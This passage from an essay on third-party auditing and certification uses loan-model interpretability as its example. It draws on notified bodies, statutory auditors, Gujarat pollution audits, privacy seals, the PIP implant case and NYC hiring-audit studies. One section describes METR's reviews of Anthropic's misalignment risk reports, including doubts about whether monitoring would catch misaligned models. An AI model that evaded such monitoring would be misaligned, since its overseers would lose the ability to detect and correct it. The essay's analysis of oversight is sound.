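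A reviewer who finds a fault needs the authority to refuse approval, and the refusal must have consequences. A notified body must withhold its certificate from a system that does not comply, and the provider then can't lawfully sell the system in the EU. The body must also report refusals to its supervising authority and inform other notified bodies, which makes it harder for the provider to get a certificate from one of them. If the body does poor work, the authority can suspend or withdraw its designation. The lender's auditor has none of these powers if she works only under a contract, and the lender can ignore a critical report from her.

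Statutory auditors, who check company accounts, are an example of a profession whose qualifications and powers are set by law. EU law requires them to pass an examination and complete at least three years of practical training, mostly under an approved auditor. In the UK, practising while ineligible is a criminal offence. An auditor has the right to see the company's books at any time and can demand explanations from its staff, who commit an offence if they knowingly mislead her. In the EU, auditors of banks, insurers and listed companies must also tell the supervisor about serious breaches of the law they discover.

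| Reviewer | What she can see | What happens if she objects | To whom she must report | What she can lose for bad work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own staff | Everything | Her managers decide | Her managers | Her job |
| Holder of a voluntary credential | Whatever the client allows | The client can ignore her or hire someone else | The client | The title, but not the right to do the work |
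| Notified body | Documents and data, and the model's parameters as a last resort | The provider can't lawfully sell the system | The authority that supervises it | Its designation |
| Statutory auditor | The company's books and explanations from its staff | The published accounts carry her objection | The shareholders, and in some cases a supervisor | The right to practise |

Legal powers do not guarantee good audits, but they let a regulator punish auditors for poor work. KPMG approved the construction company Carillion's accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2018. In 2023 the UK's accounting regulator fined KPMG £21 million for its work and excluded the partner in charge from his professional body for ten years. Auditors of AI explanations who hold only a voluntary title face no comparable penalties. Accountants work to detailed auditing standards, but nobody has written equivalent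 standards for checking the explanation in a refusal letter, so a regulator could not yet punish these auditors fairly.

### Expert review without a licence

Some of the most thorough reviews of AI companies come from people with no formal accreditation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. These reviews concern catastrophic risk, not interpretability, but they show how access affects what an expert can conclude.

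In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments.

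They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They had much less faith in the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

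An expert who reads a report, even a candid internal one, can find gaps in its argument but cannot check whether the monitoring it describes works. An auditor would be in a similar position if she approved the loan model because the loans were small, without establishing that the letters were true. Her approval would give little assurance once the lender started offering mortgages. The case for low risk based on limited capabilities likewise weakens with each more capable model.

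METR had seen more in other reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and other internal material, answered questions in writing and let METR interview staff. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) received non-public evidence and answers to more than two dozen questions. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that the risk from AI automating research was very low, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A notified body that reached such a verdict would have had to refuse a certificate, whereas METR could only publish its view.

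METR has had wider access at several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said deeper access had let it put limits on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

Access grew again in the autumn. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team spent more than eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. It interviewed employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

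METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a more specific conclusion. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but adds that those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The review covered a different part of the August risk report, so its findings do not directly test what the October reviewers missed.

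The deeper access made it harder for readers to check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could say when its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

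That is more honest than saying nothing, but much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny reports that different choices in analysing one benchmark index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast. A reader who can't see the evidence has to trust METR's judgement on such choices, as a buyer would have to trust a certifier who approved the loan model without publishing its tests.

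Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. Financial auditors check standardised claims with settled methods, while AI companies make few structured claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and there is no agreed way to measure that risk. She worries that safety standards can't develop if everyone relies on opaque judgement. The argument applies less strongly to explanations, because a lender's claim that it refused a loan because of the applicant's debts is specific enough for an auditor to test.

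*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects more to METR's position than to its methods. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that such reviewers would meet the independence rules for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated.

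Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledge to work with independent evaluators. These commitments address part of the criticism, but Anthropic can still end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

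## Does paid independent review keep a standard honest?

A lender that wants a certificate for its loan model normally chooses the certifier and pays its fee. A certifier that often refuses certificates may therefore lose customers to a more lenient one. Even when the AI Act requires assessment by a notified body, the provider can generally choose which one.

A vague criterion makes leniency easier because the certifier doesn't have to lie. Suppose a standard requires explanations to be "meaningful to the user", and a refusal letter gives "credit history" as its only reason. A certifier that wants to keep the lender's business can approve the letter on the grounds that applicants know what a credit history is, even though they can't tell which part of theirs counted against them. The certifier may believe this reading is right.

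### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on paid reviewers, from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit an audit of their emissions every year. The plants chose and paid their auditors, although audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit, but measuring everything properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

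The trial covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the researchers and the state regulator changed four things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
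- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat checks found that 59% did. The auditors reported readings just below the limit, where they attract little attention, for 73% of plants. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

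The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed one. Better incentives therefore changed how the same firms behaved, rather than simply attracting more honest firms.

Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so only the dirtiest plants had much reason to clean up.

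Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. Some auditors still cheated. Auditors reported 39% of the reformed plants as just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

### Websites that paid for a privacy seal

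In the 2000s, a website could pay an organisation such as TRUSTe for a seal to show visitors that it handled their data responsibly. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared sites with and without seals among about half a million popular sites, using data from a company that automatically tested sites for junk mail, unwanted software and scams. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

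Edelman attributes the gap to adverse selection, in which a seal that is easy to get appeals most to sites that visitors would otherwise distrust. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had required no changes in response.

TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before it was approved. Both claims fit the study's result, since a bad site can improve and still be worse than average. Edelman sat on the advisory board of the company that supplied the data. A better objection than TRUSTe's is that the tests covered practices its rules did not restrict, such as sending large amounts of email. But visitors who saw the seal probably didn't know which practices it left out,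 and a loan applicant who sees the word "interpretable" on a certificate would be in the same position. The lender whose model is hardest to understand may also want that certificate most, because a rival with a one-page scorecard can publish the scorecard instead.

Payment by the client can't fully explain TRUSTe's record, because a rival seal, BBBOnLine, charged similar fees and did not attract the worst sites. Only three of BBBOnLine's 287 sites were untrustworthy, though that number is too small to prove that the seal was better than none. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail than TRUSTe did, but it was slow, had a backlog, and eventually closed its privacy seal to new applicants.

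### The implants that passed

A notified body has a legal duty as well as a commercial interest, but it can still miss a fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants from cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, acting as PIP's notified body, had assessed the company's quality system. Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed after the French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). She argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the silicone.

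The Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine the devices, as Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* reports. But it had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, note that the Court recognised that the notified body's role was meant to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from the body.

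National courts have disagreed. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, while German courts rejected similar claims, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017, but in another PIP case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

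EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years. The AI Act requires periodic audits and lets the notified body run extra tests during them, but it does not require unannounced visits. A surprise check of a loan model could be as simple as asking for last week's refusal letters and rerunning the deployed model on those applications. A certifier that examines only a file the lender prepared relies on the lender's honesty, as TÜV Rheinland relied on PIP's.

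### New York's hiring audits

AI auditing offers less evidence, partly because many audits have only been proposed. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a 2026 review of research on auditing whole AI systems, found that over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals and that most lacked an external, independent auditor.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

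Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find, by 11 auditors. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 by definition, but 54% of the audits reported at least one that did, mostly because auditors differed on which groups to include in the comparison. Some auditors used invented test data, and in one case a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. One auditor gave "passed" verdicts even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool. This doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient, because clients with bad results could have abandoned their tools or looked for another auditor.

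Employers also have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their tools, so when an employer publishes no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or exempt. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" in an earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024).

The city's enforcement did not make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

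The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget and a more aggressive commissioner, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study.

Not all of this applies to interpretability. Missing data on race and sex caused many of the problems, and a reviewer who checks refusal letters can do much of her work without such data by rerunning the model. In other respects an interpretability review would be more vulnerable. Auditors calculated the impact ratio in different ways even though it is a simple division defined by law, and "meaningful to the user" leaves far more to their judgement. An interpretability certifier who fails a model also has to deny the client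 a certificate, whereas New York's auditors can report a poor ratio without that consequence because the law has no pass mark.

### When honest reviewers disagree

Even reviewers with nothing to gain may interpret a criterion differently. A committee can find out how often this happens by having two of them assess the same systems separately. Suppose each passes 80 of 100 systems, and they reach the same verdict on 74.

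| | Reviewer B passes | Reviewer B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A passes | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| Reviewer A fails | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Agreement of 74% sounds respectable, but two reviewers who passed 80% of systems at random would often agree by luck. Both would pass a system 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so they would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement on chance the reviewers achieve:

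κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.19, a lender's result depends heavily on which reviewer it hires. Of the 20 systems that reviewer A fails, B passes 13. If every refused developer could apply to the other reviewer, 93 of the 100 systems would get a certificate instead of 80, even with both reviewers honest and neither changing her mind.

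The New York figures look even worse. If the Comptroller's 17 problems were in 17 different audits, and the city's one problem was in one of those, the two offices agreed on 16 of the 32 audits, with a kappa of about 0.05. This estimate is rough because some audits may have had several problems, and the Comptroller called them only potential problems.

Kappa can also exaggerate disagreement when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of experts judged whether criticisms in human-written reviews of scientific papers were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of the criticisms, but their kappa was only 0.12. Another measure, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gave 0.81. For the two reviewers in the table, AC1 would be 0.62, compared with a kappa of 0.19. A committee should therefore publish the whole table. The most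 useful fact in it is that, of the 33 systems that at least one reviewer failed, both failed only seven.

Studies of AI assessment suggest that agreement between assessors depends on how concrete the criterion is. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers scored how well developers' reports and other evaluations covered topics such as bias and privacy. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa), was 0.75 on one set of reports and 0.83 on another. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 60% and were within one point on nearly all the others. They disagreed mostly when a document described a control but they had no evidence of its use to inspect.

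*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) used three language models to judge transcripts of tests on other models. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was between 0.63 and 0.75 for defined behaviours, such as going along with a harmful request, but only between −0.04 and 0.15 for how realistic the test scenarios were. People might agree more often, but "realistic", like "meaningful", is open to interpretation.

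None of these studies asked human reviewers to judge explanations, so a committee that wants to use "meaningful to the user" should first run its own trial to see whether reviewers agree when they apply it. If they disagree, the committee could replace the phrase with a task, such as having applicants predict what would reverse the decision. High agreement wouldn't be enough by itself, because two reviewers who pass every letter that lists three reasons will agree perfectly even if all the reasons are false.

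### Which remedies would carry over?

The Gujarat reform depended on repeat checks, which worked because a second engineer could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. Similarly, a second reviewer can check whether a refusal letter is true by rerunning the same model. If one in ten of the lender's letters gives a false reason, a random sample of 20 letters has about an 88% chance of including at least one that does. An accreditation body could check letters this way for a sample of each certifier's clients and suspend certifiers that had missed too many false reasons.

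Nobody can repeat a measurement of "meaningful to the user" in this way. If the second reviewer disagrees, the first may have been careless or may have read the phrase differently. Paying reviewers for accuracy would then reward them for guessing the second reviewer's opinion. A committee therefore has to fix the criterion before it can do much about reviewers' incentives.

Random assignment would stop a lender from shopping for a lenient certifier, and certifiers would gain nothing from a reputation for leniency. If the criterion were vague, however, the result would depend on which certifier was assigned, which would be fairer than shopping but no more informative. Random assignment also requires enough competent certifiers with no ties to the lender, and there may be few at first.

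Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform support one another. A flat fee from a common pool does little if the plant can still choose its auditor, and random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the work. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can undo the effect of higher pay with a bribe. A regulator that adopted only the cheapest part, perhaps a rule that certifiers must rotate every few years, shouldn't expect Gujarat's results, because Gujarat already had such a rule when its auditors were inventing readings.

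Published reports have a good record of exposing bad reviews. Researchers and the Comptroller found the faults in New York's audits because employers had to post summaries. But some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive that keeps every version. An archive for interpretability certification should also include refusals, so that buyers can see how often each certifier rejects a system and whether a developer has tried several certifiers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that prevent developers from shopping among auditors, and observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. It would let auditors publish summaries or redacted reports, which would protect trade secrets but give outsiders less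 to check.

Liability would give certifiers a reason to be careful even with a client they want to keep. Edelman suggested it for the worst mistakes, and pointed out that TRUSTe told visitors in its terms not to rely on its certificates. The PIP litigation shows that suing a certifier can be slow and uncertain, even over an implant filled with the wrong silicone. An applicant given a false reason for her refusal would have more trouble, because she would have to prove that a competent reviewer would have noticed it and that it made a difference to her. If the standard required only a "meaningful" explanation, the certifier could argue that its reading of the word was reasonable. Liability would work better if certifiers had to rerun the model on a sample of letters, because a court could easily establish whether they had done so.

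### Would strict review favour large firms?

Thorough reviews cost more, and much of the cost doesn't depend on the size of the client. If a review of a loan model costs £30,000, a lender that makes 1,000 decisions a year pays £30 per decision, while one that makes a million pays 3p. Small lenders might give up their own models and rent one from a large company, which would leave applicants with fewer alternatives. Large firms might therefore welcome strict rules. *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo*, in the trade publication Datamation, made a similar complaint that some honest sites couldn't afford privacy seals while dubious ones could.

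The objection about cost is valid, but cheap reviews are not a good solution. Gujarat's audits were cheap because auditors skipped some of the work, so the plants paid for reports that weren't backed by full audits. The reformed fee was nearly twice the old price, and research funds covered it, so the trial doesn't show whether small plants could have afforded it.

Lenders could share the cost more fairly through a common pool if each contributed according to the number of decisions its model makes. At 10p per decision, the small lender would pay £100 and the large one £100,000, and the pool would pay for both reviews. The AI Act takes a milder approach, requiring notified bodies to take the size of smaller providers into account when setting fees. Regulators could also match the depth of the review to the system. A certifier can check a one-page scorecard in an afternoon, while a model with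 twenty interacting inputs needs reruns, repeat checks and tests with applicants. If fees reflected that work, a small lender could keep its costs down by choosing a model that people can read.
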